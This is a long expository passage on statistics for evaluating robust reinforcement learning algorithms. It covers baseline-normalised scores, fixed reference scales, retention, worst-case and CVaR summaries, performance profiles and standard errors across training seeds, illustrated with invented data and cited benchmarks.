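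An algorithm with an average reward above 1.00 can still earn less than the standard algorithm in the nominal environment, as the invented Algorithm B does. Queeney and colleagues report that OTP also earned less there in most cases, even though its average over the test range was 6% higher. An engineer whose machines rarely differ from the nominal one could lose reward by choosing OTP, though its lower cost might still justify the choice.

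The normalised costs don't show whether an algorithm is safe. With a budget of 100, an algorithm that halves the baseline's cost is within budget if the baseline's cost is 120, but over budget if it is 300. Satisfaction rates do show this, so the two papers are right to report them alongside the ratios.

Normalised cost depends on the choice of baseline. The Lagrangian version of the standard algorithm is as conventional as the CRPO version, but its cost is 17% lower. Using it as the baseline would raise OTP's normalised cost from 0.34 to roughly 0.34/0.83, or 0.41. Calculating the exact value would require the separate results for every task and environment, because dividing one arithmetic mean of ratios by another doesn't generally give the mean ratio under the new baseline.

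### The baseline's own sampling error

The baseline's averages are estimated from a few trained policies, five per task in these two papers, and another five would have given different averages. The baseline's score doesn't show this uncertainty because it is 1.00 by construction.

With the long pole, the four A policies receive rewards of 300, 100, 260 and 140. B's ratio of 1.75 is its reward divided by their average of 200. Without A2, the average would be 233 and the ratio 1.50. Without A1, the average would be 167 and the ratio 2.10. Leaving out one baseline policy can therefore change B's apparent lead from 75% to as little as 50% or as much as 110%.

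If the errors in the two averages are independent and fairly small, the relative standard error of a ratio is approximately

√((SE_A / *R̄*_A)² + (SE_B / *R̄*_B)²)

where SE is the standard error of each average. In this case A's relative error is 24% and B's is 9%, for a combined 25%. The ratio of 1.75 has a standard error of about 0.44, nearly all of it from the baseline. Training more B policies would hardly help. Training more A policies would, and it would also improve every other comparison in the table.

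The same error affects every row. If the baseline's policies happen to do badly in one environment, all the other algorithms look better there. Six of the seven alternatives that use CRPO have a normalised reward above 1.00, but these are not six independent pieces of evidence that robust training increases reward.

Noise in the denominator also pushes ratios upwards on average, because an unusually low baseline raises the ratio by more than an equally unusual high one lowers it. For two equally good algorithms with independent errors, the expected ratio is about 1 plus the square of the baseline's relative error. Algorithm A's relative error of 24% in the long-pole environment gives an expected ratio of 1.06, so a second set of policies from the same algorithm would appear about 6% better than the first on average. The bias is much smaller where the baseline is reliable, but small leads,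 such as the 1.02 for one version of domain randomisation, are weak evidence unless the baseline's error is known.

### Fixed reference scores

Chen and colleagues avoid dividing by another algorithm's score in each environment. They fix two reference scores per task, *R*min and *R*max, and use the same pair for every algorithm, training seed and altered setting. For the hopper, these are −20.27 and 3,234.3, so a return of 1,607 scores 50:

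100 × (1,607 + 20.27) / (3,234.3 + 20.27) = 50

On a fixed scale, normalising the return from each of a task's environments and then averaging gives the same score as averaging the returns and then normalising. An environment where every algorithm fails contributes low scores. If the designers add a constant to the reward or double it, and adjust the references to match, the scores stay the same.

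The scores of different tasks are comparable only to the extent that the references are, and those of Chen and colleagues come from several kinds of source:

| Task | *R*min | *R*max | What *R*max represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −20.27 | 3,234.3 | Published return of an expert policy |
| Half-cheetah | −280.18 | 12,135.0 | Published return of an expert policy |
| Racing car | −30.44 | 900 | Conventional threshold for solving the task |
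| Reaching arm | −8.42 | 0 | Highest possible reward |
| U-shaped maze | 0.23 | 5.5 | Limit set by the robot's movement |
| Open maze | 0 | 3.28 | Nominal score of IQL |
| Lunar lander | −213.9 | 136.9 | Nominal score of IQL |
| Pushing arm | −146.2 | −23.97 | Nominal score of PPO |
| Humanoid | 0 | 37.30 | Nominal score of PPO |

IQL is a standard algorithm that learns from stored data. In most tasks, *R*min is the score of a random policy, but for the humanoid it is zero, and for the open maze it is the score for reaching no goals.

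A score of 100 is therefore the highest possible for the reaching arm, but for the lunar lander it only means doing as well as IQL under normal conditions. A return of 200 on the lander would score 118. Averaging over tasks counts a score of 80 as equally good in both.

The references also determine how much each task counts towards the average. Suppose one algorithm leads by 40 points of return on the lunar lander, and another leads by 300 on the hopper. On the scale above, these leads become 11.4 and 9.2 points, so the first algorithm has the higher average over the two tasks. If the lander's upper reference were 250 instead of 136.9, the first algorithm's lead would be only 8.6 points, and the second would have the higher average. Changing a reference can therefore alter the overall ranking even though the order within each task stays the same.

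Where *R*max is the score of a trained algorithm, it contains sampling error too. A lucky PPO run would lower every normalised humanoid score by the same factor. This is less harmful than an error in a baseline ratio, because it doesn't change the relative results between environments of the same task.

Chen and colleagues don't clip their scores to the range from 0 to 100. Clipping would hide the difference between a policy that matches the upper reference and one that exceeds it, and between a random policy and one that does worse than random. But without clipping, one very bad result can dominate an average. In the pushing task, a return of −400 would score about −208. Averaged with two tasks at 80, that gives −16, compared with 53 after clipping at zero. Neither average shows that the algorithm does well on two tasks and fails on the third, so readers need the score for each task either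 way.

On the unclipped scale, robust algorithms as a group scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest of the four severity levels and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Each point is 1% of the distance between the references, not of the return. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that robust training helps proportionally less under severe changes. For example, if the standard algorithms' average had fallen from 60 to 30, the relative lead would have stayed at 17%.

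Even on a fixed scale, the size of an improvement depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues tested three algorithms that use generative models of the environment's dynamics to help train a policy from stored data. As a group, these scored 9.8 points above the average of the six standard algorithms. But all three are built on IQL, and their lead over IQL was only 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9. Most of the 9.8 points therefore reflects a strong starting algorithm rather than the added method. Queeney and Benosman's baseline better isolates the added method, because every algorithm in their comparison uses the same policy update.

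### Retention

Retention compares a policy with itself, so it is useful for finding which changes harm the policy most. The results given earlier for Chen and colleagues' battery-inserting robot policy are retentions of 0.95 under the largest tested change in gravity and 0.33 under the strongest image blur.

The underlying score measures how closely the robot's joints follow a recorded demonstration, so a retention of 0.95 doesn't mean the robot inserts 95% as many batteries. A small deviation at the wrong moment could make the insertion fail, while a large one earlier might be harmless. The results also come from a single trained model, and a model from another training run could have different weaknesses.

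Retention is much less suitable for comparing algorithms, because high retention is easier to achieve when the nominal score is low. The table adds invented data for a third algorithm, C, which barely manages to swing up the pole.

| Algorithm | Return: short, nominal, long | Retention, short pole | Retention, long pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 680, 900, 200 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| B | 700, 830, 350 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
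| C | 190, 200, 180 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

C has by far the best retention and the lowest return in every environment. A policy that never moved the cart could have even better retention, close to 1, because it would earn about the same tiny return with every pole.

An improvement can also lower retention. If further training raised A's nominal return from 900 to 950 and left its returns with the other poles unchanged, its long-pole retention would fall from 0.22 to 0.21. The new policies would look less robust even though they would be at least as good as the old ones with every pole.

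Reporting the nominal score next to retention prevents this misreading. The ratio of two algorithms' returns in any environment is the ratio of their nominal returns multiplied by the ratio of their retentions. For B and A with the long pole:

350/200 = (830/900) × (0.42/0.22) ≈ 0.92 × 1.90 = 1.75

B's nominal performance is 8% lower than A's, but B retains a 90% larger fraction of it under perturbation, so its perturbed performance is 75% higher than A's. C retains 4.05 times the fraction that A does, but its nominal performance is only 0.22 times A's, so it still performs worse than A under perturbation (0.22 × 4.05 = 0.90).

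Retention, like a baseline ratio, requires a meaningful zero. If a pushing policy earns −30 in the nominal environment and −90 in a perturbed one, dividing the raw returns gives a retention of 3, as if the perturbation had helped. Subtracting *R*min from both returns before dividing corrects this. With *R*min = −146.2, the policy keeps (−90 + 146.2)/(−30 + 146.2), or 48%, of its nominal advantage over a random policy. The upper reference score cancels out, so this version of retention depends only on *R*min and the two returns.

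## Summarising a whole family of environments

An algorithm tested on a large family of environments can have thousands of scores, one for each policy in each environment. To rank algorithms, researchers reduce each one's scores to a single number, and the ranking can depend on how they do it. The table shows seven summaries of the returns in the invented data, where each algorithm has twelve scores (four policies, each tested with three poles).

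| Summary | A | B | What it tells a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal environment only | 900 | 830 | Expected return if the physics never changes |
| Mean | 593 | 627 | Expected return if the three poles are equally common |
| Worst environment | 200 | 350 | Lowest expected return with any pole in the family |
| Worst quarter of scores | 167 | 327 | Average return in the worst quarter of cases |
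| Lower quartile | 280 | 400 | Three quarters of cases earn at least this |
| Interquartile mean | 650 | 672 | Average return without the best and worst quarters |
| Upper quartile | 890 | 820 | One quarter of cases earn at least this |

A case here is one policy with one pole. The worst-environment figure is the lowest of the averages across the four policies for each pole, which is the average for the long pole. B leads on the mean and on every summary of the poor results, while A leads in the nominal environment and in the upper quartile.

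Nominal performance can be a poor guide to behaviour under stress. *ARCUS-H* (2026) tested 7 algorithms in 9 environments with ten seeds each, and counted a policy as collapsed when its stability score fell below a threshold based on the same run before the stress began. Under inverted reward feedback, the correlation between return and collapse rate was +0.14 (p = 0.36), so policies with higher returns were not detectably less likely to collapse.

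### The average and the worst case

The mean is the natural summary for the owner of many machines, provided that its weights match how often each condition occurs. It lets a high return in one environment make up for a failure in another. The worst-case score does not:

worst-case score = min over *e* of *R̄*(*e*)

The worst-case score requires no assumption about how common each environment is, only that the machine's physics stays within the test family. It suits an engineer who has to install one policy without knowing which conditions it will meet.

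The minimum has the weakness of depending on a single environment, often one at the edge of a range that the designer chose. If the invented family also included an extra-long pole with which A earned 60 and B earned 50, B would go from leading by 150 points in the worst case to trailing by 10, even though both algorithms essentially fail with that pole.

The minimum also depends on whether researchers average over policies before or after taking it. If one policy earns 100 and 800 in two environments and another earns 800 and 100, averaging first gives 450 in each environment, so the minimum is 450. Taking each policy's minimum first and then averaging gives 100. Someone who will install a single policy needs the second figure, because either policy earns only 100 in its worst environment.

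Zouitine and colleagues report average and worst-case scores for five algorithms on five simulated robots, using grids that vary three physical parameters. TD3 is a standard algorithm trained only in the nominal environment. Domain randomisation trains for the average over the parameter range, while M2TD3 trains against an adversary that picks bad parameter values from the same range. RARL's adversary pushes the robot, and NR-MDP's adversary mixes its own commands into the policy's. Scores in both columns are scaled so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

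| Algorithm | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RARL | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation and M2TD3 rank in opposite orders in the average and worst-case columns, as do TD3 and RARL. On a four-legged robot, domain randomisation had a raw return of about 7,500 on average but only 20 in its worst environment, while Zouitine and colleagues measured about 5,600 and 2,300 for M2TD3. On the half-cheetah, RARL's worst-case return was 334 points higher than TD3's, but its average was more than 2,100 points lower.

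Domain randomisation and M2TD3, the two leading algorithms, each did best on the summary that matched its training objective. Reporting only the average therefore favours domain randomisation, and reporting only the worst case favours M2TD3. On the half-cheetah, the choice of summary hardly mattered, because domain randomisation had a much higher average and about the same worst case.

### Noise makes the worst case look worse

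A worst-case score from a limited number of rollouts has the reverse of the maximisation bias described earlier, because the lowest measured average tends to come from an environment with bad luck. If *R̂*(*e*) is the measured average in environment *e*, then

E[min *R̂*(*e*)] ≤ min E[*R̂*(*e*)]

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the equivalent result for maxima, and reversing the signs gives this one. If one environment is truly the worst, the two sides are equal only when it always has the lowest measured average.

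The bias is greatest when all environments are equally hard, because which one has the worst measured result then depends only on chance. The table gives the bias for independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error.

| Number of environments | Expected minimum, in standard errors below the truth |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Suppose a policy's true expected return is 600 in every environment and its rollouts have a standard deviation of 100. With five rollouts per environment, each average has a standard error of about 45. The measured worst case will be about 531 in a family of 10 environments and 455 in a family of 1,000. A reader could easily mistake this difference for evidence that the larger family contains harder environments.

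The bias can be larger when errors are not normally distributed. Van Hasselt quotes a bound for arbitrary distributions, which is √(*n* − 1) standard errors for *n* environments with equal variances, or 3 standard errors for ten. He also cites an experiment in which Varma and Simon tuned a classifier on an artificial problem where its true error rate was 50%. The lowest error rate they measured across the settings was 41.7%.

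Training more policies doesn't remove the bias if researchers take each policy's minimum before averaging. Averaging ten minima that are each about 145 points too low gives a more precise result that is still about 145 points too low. For costs, the worst case is a maximum, so the same bias makes policies look more dangerous than they are.

The bias can also change a ranking, because it is largest for algorithms that perform evenly across environments. Suppose one algorithm earns 500 in all ten environments, and another earns 800 in nine and 480 in the tenth. The first has the better worst case. But if each environment's score has a standard error of 30, the first algorithm's measured minimum will average about 454. The second's will average about 480, because its worst environment is so far below the others that noise is very unlikely to change which one scores lowest.

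As with tuned settings, the remedy is to use separate data for selection and scoring. The researcher finds the environment with the lowest average, reruns the policy there with new evaluation seeds, and reports only the new average.

The rescored result errs in the other direction, because the chosen environment may not be the worst one, and its true score is then higher than the true minimum. Van Hasselt proves the corresponding result for cross-validation, which also selects with one part of the data and scores with another. The error disappears if all environments are equally hard, because every choice is then a worst case. On average, the true worst case lies between the original minimum and the rescored value, so reporting both is useful.

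van Hasselt notes that in general no estimator is free of bias, and shows that the error from fresh data can be larger than the error it replaces. Concentrating rollouts on the likely candidates reduces it. For 1,000 environments, a researcher could run 5 rollouts in each, another 100 in each of the 20 lowest, and a final 100 in the lowest of those. Reporting only the final 100 avoids the selection bias, and the whole procedure takes 7,100 rollouts, compared with 100,000 for running 100 in every environment.

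### The worst fraction and the quantiles

The average of the worst fraction is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. Statisticians call it the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For equally weighted scores sorted from lowest to highest, *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ ≤ … ≤ *x*_N, and a fraction α that covers *m* = α*N* of them, it is

CVaR_α = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*_m) / *m*

The average of the worst fraction α of scores equals the mean when α = 1, and the minimum when that fraction contains only one score (*m* = 1). The worst quarter of A's twelve scores is 100, 140 and 260, which average 167. If the family represents the conditions in use, this is the average return a user can expect in the worst quarter of cases. Like the mean, this summary depends on how the environments are weighted, so adding many mild ones changes which scores count among the worst.

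Selection also biases CVaR downwards, but in a large family it biases the minimum more. If all environments are equally hard, the measured average of the worst 10% is about 1.75 standard errors too low, whether the family has 200 environments or 2,000. The bias of the minimum keeps growing with the size of the family. Researchers should fix α before they see the scores, since a value chosen afterwards can favour one algorithm.

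A quantile is the score that a given share of cases reach or exceed. If the 10th percentile is 400, at least nine in ten cases score 400 or more. This is easy to explain to a user with a minimum performance requirement, but it leaves out how bad the remaining cases are. They could all score 390 or all score zero, and CVaR would show the difference but the quantile would not.

Readers of any summary of poor results need to know whether those results come from hard environments, poor training runs or unlucky rollouts. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced RARL, trained 50 policies per task with different seeds and plotted the reward at each percentile of the trained policies. The low end of that plot shows what a poor training run produces, but it doesn't identify the physical changes that cause failures.

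A single policy's return can also vary between rollouts. Flageat, Lim and Cully point out in *Beyond Expected Return* that the usual evaluation reports only the expected return and ignores this variation. A policy that always gets a return of 500 has the same expected return as one that gets 0 or 1,000 with equal probability. Averaging over rollouts before looking for the worst environment removes this difference, so a user who can't tolerate a single failed episode also needs a tail summary of the rollouts.

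### Why the interquartile mean hides failures

The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Dropping 100, 140, 260, 900, 900 and 920 from A's twelve returns leaves six that average 650. If the three lowest returns all fell to zero, the interquartile mean would still be 650, while the mean would fall from 593 to 552 and the average of the worst quarter from 167 to 0.

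Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended this summary for a different purpose, comparing algorithms over suites of tasks, such as video games, with only 3 to 10 training runs per task. A few games with extreme scores can dominate the mean. The median avoids this, but it wouldn't change if the scores in nearly half the games were zero, and it is imprecise with few runs.

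They tested these summaries on five algorithms, each trained 100 times on 26 Atari games. In one test, they artificially raised an algorithm's scores to create an improvement of known size. The median needed about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and about 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The interquartile mean needed fewer. It is a sensible measure of typical performance when an extreme score is more likely to be a quirk of one game than what the study is meant to measure.

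The lowest scores may be the reason for running a robustness test. Suppose a standard algorithm scores 800 in 16 of 20 environments and 50 in the other 4, while a robust one scores 780 in the same 16 and 700 in the other 4. The robust algorithm prevents all four failures but scores 20 points lower in the other 16 environments.

| Summary | Standard algorithm | Robust algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 650 | 764 |
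| Worst environment | 50 | 700 |
| Interquartile mean | 800 | 780 |

The interquartile mean ranks the standard algorithm first because all four of its failures are in the lowest quarter of scores, which the interquartile mean discards. The score reflects less of a robust method's improvement when that improvement is concentrated in a few difficult environments.

Trimming extreme scores can still help after researchers have computed a worst case for each task. In the worst-case results of Zouitine and colleagues, NR-MDP averages −0.58, mostly because it scores −2.22 on a task where a humanoid has to stand up. Its raw return on that task was only about 25% below TD3's, but scores are normalised by the gap between TD3 and M2TD3, which was only about 7,300 points. That gap is unreliable, because the returns of M2TD3's ten policies had a standard deviation of about 24,300. Dropping the highest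 and lowest of the five task scores raises NR-MDP's average to −0.22. This limits the influence of that gap, and each remaining score still describes its task's worst environment.

Trimming over policies instead of tasks is appropriate for describing a typical training run. It is less appropriate for a team that can train only once, because their one policy may perform like those that were trimmed.

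### Showing the whole distribution

A performance profile shows, for every possible threshold τ, the share of scores above it:

*F*(τ) = (number of scores greater than τ) / *N*

For the invented data, a few points on the two profiles are:

| Threshold τ | 250 | 350 | 500 | 800 | 870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A's scores above τ | 83% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of B's scores above τ | 100% | 83% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

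The two profiles cross, so the choice depends on the return the user needs. A user who needs a return above 350 would prefer B, and one who needs a return above 870 would prefer A. If one profile were at least as high as the other everywhere and higher somewhere, its algorithm would be the better choice for every threshold, which is called stochastic dominance. If no score is negative, the area under a profile equals the mean score.

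Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, suggest plotting quantiles instead. This plot shows the same information with the axes swapped, so the horizontal axis is the share of cases and the vertical axis is the score. They find it easier to read when the goal is a high score, because a higher curve means better performance.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes a related single number, the optimality gap, as the proportion of scores that miss a threshold γ, assuming that improvements beyond γ don't matter. With γ = 500, this is one third for both invented algorithms. Averaging the shortfall, max(0, γ − score), over all twelve scores gives 100 for A and 50 for B, so the scores that miss the threshold miss it by twice as much on average for A as for B.

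Profiles and quantile plots don't show which environment produced each score. Two algorithms could have identical profiles even if one fails with short poles and the other with long ones. A curve of score against the physical quantity keeps this information. In the invented data, B leads by 20 points with the short pole, A by 70 with the nominal pole and B by 150 with the long pole. If returns vary linearly between the tested lengths, A stays ahead from the nominal length until about 78% of the way to the short pole or 32% of the way to the long one. An engineer who knows the lengths in use can choose an algorithm from the curve, though the crossing points are rough because only three poles were tested.

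A curve can show how the score varies with one parameter, and a coloured grid can show two. Families with more parameters need a summary, but researchers can still plot the score against each parameter while averaging over the others. Averaging can hide failures that occur only at particular combinations of parameter values, so it is useful to list the worst environments as well.

### The weights inside a nested average

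Many benchmarks average in stages. As described earlier, Chen and colleagues average the settings within each factor, then the factors within each task, and then the tasks. Every stage uses equal weights, but the settings end up with unequal ones:

weight of a setting = 1 / (number of tasks × factors in its task × settings in its factor)

The table applies this to the six tasks for algorithms that learn by interacting with the simulator, which have 110 settings in total.

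| Task | Factors | Settings per factor | Weight of one setting | Task's share, nested | Task's share, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-cheetah and walker (each) | 3 | 8 | 0.7% | 17% | 22% |
| Racing car | 3 | 6 | 0.9% | 17% | 16% |
| U-shaped maze | 3 | 4 | 1.4% | 17% | 11% |
| Reaching arm | 2 | 4 | 2.1% | 17% | 7% |

One setting for the reaching arm counts three times as much toward the overall score as one for the hopper. If an algorithm's score drops from 80 to 0 in a single hopper setting, the overall score falls by about 0.6 points. The same drop in a single reaching setting lowers it by 1.7 points. In either case, someone reading only the overall score would hardly notice that the robot had failed completely in one setting.

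The kinds of physical change also have unequal weights in the overall score. Motor strength, which is a factor in all six tasks, accounts for 36%, changes in body shape for 31%, and gravity for 17%. Friction and attacks on the actions together account for the remaining 17%. These percentages follow from the list of tasks and factors, not from measurements of how often motors weaken or robots change shape.

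Weighting tasks equally can also give extra influence to a problem that appears in many slight variants, as Jordan and colleagues warn. Half of the six tasks here are walking or running robots with the same three factors. Chen and colleagues found that algorithms that reuse old experience generally did better on these robots, while algorithms that learn only from recent experience did better on the U-shaped maze and racing car tasks. Adding another running robot would therefore raise the overall scores of the first group relative to the second.

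Jordan and colleagues propose setting the weights through a game. One player picks an algorithm to maximise the score, and an opponent picks the environment and a reference algorithm to minimise it. The score is the probability that a run of the chosen algorithm does at least as well as a run of the reference. The game's equilibrium determines the weights, so an algorithm can't gain much by doing well on an over-represented type of task.

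With this approach, the weights depend on which algorithms are included, so adding one can change the weights and therefore every algorithm's score. The weights also don't estimate how common each environment is, so the scores don't predict average performance in use.

### What the RobustRLlib averages show

In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, both robust and standard algorithms did worse as the changes became more severe, and the robust group's lead fell from 10.3 points to 5.1. The size of this lead is uncertain because the two groups contain different mixes of algorithms. Six of the 14 robust algorithms learn by interaction, compared with two of the 6 standard ones. The others learn from stored data and are tested on a partly different set of tasks. If the group scores are plain averages over algorithms, and algorithms that learn by interaction score 20 points higher for reasons unrelated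 to robustness, the difference in mix alone would give the robust group a lead of about 2 points.

Comparing each robust algorithm with the standard algorithm it extends avoids this problem, as in the earlier example of generative models. Algorithms that alter the environment during interactive training gained 9.6 points over the whole standard group and 6.6 over the standard algorithms they extend. For a group that modifies or adds to stored data, the corresponding gains were 7.6 and −0.1. Only one algorithm in that group has a matching standard version, so the −0.1 doesn't show that the whole group is ineffective.

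Chen and colleagues also conclude that the type of change a method targets doesn't reliably predict where it does best. The hopper results described earlier support this only in part. Domain randomisation and the algorithm trained against false sensor readings each did best under the type of change it was designed for. But domain randomisation also did best under delays, and the other algorithm under altered actions, though no algorithm in the library specifically targets either change. Among algorithms that learn from stored data, the leader varied with the source of change. A method's stated purpose is a reasonable first guide to how it will perform under the change it was designed for, but a poor guide to how it will perform under others. An average over all the changes hides this difference.

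## Standard errors across independently trained policies

In the invented data, Algorithm B has an average return of 627 and Algorithm A has 593. Each average comes from four trained policies, and training four new ones would give a different average. The standard error estimates how much the average typically varies between such sets of training runs. It is easy to get wrong because a robustness test produces many scores from only a few policies.

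### Three sources of variation

The return of a rollout depends on which policy the training run happened to produce, which environment the policy is in, and the random draws during the rollout. For one algorithm on one task, a simple model adds up the effects:

return = overall mean + policy + environment + policy in that environment + rollout

The policy term is how much better or worse a policy is than the algorithm's average policy. The fourth term covers a policy's strengths and weaknesses in particular environments, such as one policy's trouble with long poles. The last four terms have standard deviations σ_P, σ_E, σ_PE and σ_R, in that order.

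Suppose a study tests *n* policies in a fixed list of *m* environments, with *K* rollouts of each policy in each environment. If the terms vary independently, the variance of the algorithm's average score is

Var = σ_P²/*n* + σ_PE²/(*nm*) + σ_R²/(*nmK*)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. It doesn't include σ_E because a repeat of the experiment would use new policies but the same environments.

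More rollouts shrink only the last term, and more environments shrink only the last two. Only training more policies shrinks the first term, so more testing cannot bring the standard error below σ_P/√*n*. The table shows this for σ_P = 50, σ_PE = 40 and σ_R = 100.

| Policies | Environments | Rollouts of each policy in each environment | Total rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 500 | 23.5 |
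| 5 | 10 | 100 | 5,000 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 11.7 |

Ten times as much testing lowers the standard error by 2% to 4%. Doubling the number of policies lowers it by 29%.

### Average within each policy first

Researchers don't have to estimate the separate variances to get the standard error. They can average all the scores of each policy, which leaves one number per policy, and then compute

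SE = *s*/√*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of those *n* numbers, calculated with *n* − 1 in the denominator. This works because the training runs are independent, and because the spread between the policies' averages already includes the effects of the rollouts and of each policy's particular weaknesses.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
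|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 633 | 527 | 647 | 567 | 593 | 57 | 28 |
| Algorithm B | 657 | 577 | 663 | 610 | 627 | 41 | 20 |

For A, the four averages differ from their mean by 40, −67, 53 and −27. The squares of these differences add up to 9,600. Dividing by 3 gives a variance of 3,200, and its square root, 57, is the standard deviation. Dividing that by √4 gives a standard error of 28.

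The same rule applies to satisfaction rates. The four A policies stay within the safety budget with two, one, three and one of the three poles, or 67%, 33%, 100% and 33%. The pooled rate is therefore 58%, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. For B, the rate is 83% with a standard error of 10 points.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to training results in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*. They trained policies to steer tiny magnetic robots through simulated blood vessels, with ten runs per setting. To compare final returns, they averaged the last 50 training iterations within each run and then compared the runs, so the 500 iterations from ten runs count as ten observations. They did the same for computing times, because data collection is slower early in training, when the robot often fails and the simulator has to reset.

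A study with several tasks has separate policies for each task. The errors are then independent, and the standard error of the average over *T* tasks is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_T²)/*T*

With five tasks and a standard error of 0.10 in each, this gives about 0.045.

### Fifty scores can be worth nine

A policy that does unusually well in one environment tends to do well in the others, so a second score from the same policy provides less information about the algorithm than a score from a new policy would. A common mistake is to treat every score as independent, for example by dividing the standard deviation by √50 instead of √5 when five policies each have a score in ten environments.

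The within-policy correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is the correlation between a policy's scores in two environments, after subtracting each environment's average:

ρ = σ_P²/(σ_P² + σ_PE² + σ_R²/*K*)

The number of independent scores that would give the same precision is

effective number = *nm*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With five policies, ten environments and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent scores is 50/5.5, or about nine. Adding environments hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed *n*/ρ, which is ten here. If the correlation were 1, the fifty scores would be equivalent to only five independent ones.

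For Algorithm A, the estimated correlation is about 0.54, so its twelve returns carry about as much information as six independent ones. Subtracting each pole's average and then treating the twelve returns as independent would give a standard error of 20 instead of 28.

A cruder version of the mistake can overstate the standard error. The standard deviation of A's twelve raw returns is 311, and dividing it by √12 gives 90. Most of that spread comes from the change in poles, since A earns 900 with the nominal pole and 200 with the long one. On a fixed list of environments, this difference is part of the result and not a source of error.

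Treating episodes as independent is the most serious mistake when there are thousands of rollouts. In the drawer-opening task of Chen and colleagues, SPiDR met the safety constraint in 84% of 5,376 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the standard error would be 0.5 percentage points. But they came from only three policies. If the three policies had rates of 74%, 84% and 94%, the standard error would be 5.8 points, more than ten times as large.

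### A fixed list or a random sample

The formula so far assumes that the environments are a fixed list and that the claim is about that list. This suits a sweep or a grid, where a designer has chosen every value. If the environments are instead random draws from a larger population, and the claim is about the population, another set of draws could have been easier or harder. The variance then has one more term:

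Var = σ_E²/*m* + σ_P²/*n* + σ_PE²/(*nm*) + σ_R²/(*nmK*)

This term can be much larger than the others. If the three invented poles were a random sample of the poles in use, A's standard error would rise from 28 to about 208. Training a thousand more policies would barely reduce it, because returns vary so much from pole to pole and the sample would still contain only three poles.

Researchers can reduce the environment term with little extra compute, since testing in another environment doesn't require another training run. With σ_E = 200, this term alone contributes a standard error of 63 with 10 environments, 20 with 100 and 6 with 1,000. In a random design, researchers need many environments and many policies, because adding more of one doesn't make up for having too few of the other.

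The standard deviation of the policies' averages does not include the error from sampling environments, because all policies face the same sample. To make claims about the whole population of environments, researchers have to estimate this error separately, using the spread between the environments' averages. The error matters less when comparing two algorithms in the same environments, because a hard sample usually lowers both scores.

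### What an error bar shows

Published plots use error bars or shaded bands for at least three different quantities. The standard deviation describes how much policies differ from one another. It settles towards a fixed value as researchers train more policies. The standard error describes the uncertainty in the mean and shrinks towards zero. A confidence interval is a multiple of the standard error, chosen so that intervals from repeated experiments would contain the true mean a stated share of the time. For roughly normal scores it is

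mean ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because *s* is itself an estimate, and a poor one when *n* is small.

Queeney and Benosman shade half a standard error across policies in their plots of return and cost, and their summary table has no error estimates. With five policies, a band this narrow contains the true mean only about 36% of the time.

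| Band on either side of the mean, five policies | Chance of containing the true mean |
|---|---|
| Half a standard error | 36% |
| One standard error | 63% |
| 1.96 standard errors | 88% |
| One standard deviation | 91% |
| 2.78 standard errors | 95% |

With five policies per algorithm, a half-standard-error band has to be widened about five and a half times to become a 95% interval. Such bands would fail to overlap about half the time even if two algorithms were equally good, so a reader can't safely conclude from a lack of overlap that the algorithms differ.

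In their humanoid and drawer tasks, Chen and colleagues average the episodes within each training seed and then report the mean and standard deviation across seeds. This order is right, and a reader can get the standard error by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of seeds. However, the drawer task has only three policies, so the 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, much further than the one standard deviation reported.

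Sun and colleagues report 95% intervals but multiply the standard error by 1.96, when the *t* distribution gives 2.26 for ten runs. Their intervals are therefore 13% too narrow and would contain the true mean about 92% of the time. The error is small with ten runs but grows quickly with fewer.

The labels can mislead even careful readers. Patterson and colleagues explain these distinctions at length in their guide, but one of its figure captions describes one standard error with ten runs as a 50% interval. The *t* distribution gives about 66%.

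The next table shows how the 95% interval narrows as the number of policies grows.

| Policies | Multiplier *t* | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.20 |

The first few additional policies narrow the confidence interval most, because they reduce both the standard error and the t multiplier. Going from three policies to five halves the interval's width, and halving it again takes about twelve policies in total.

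In the invented data, which has four policies per algorithm, the 95% intervals are 503 to 683 for A and 562 to 692 for B. Each algorithm's mean lies well inside the other's interval. The two algorithms share training seeds, so comparing policies matched by seed may be more precise than comparing these separate intervals.

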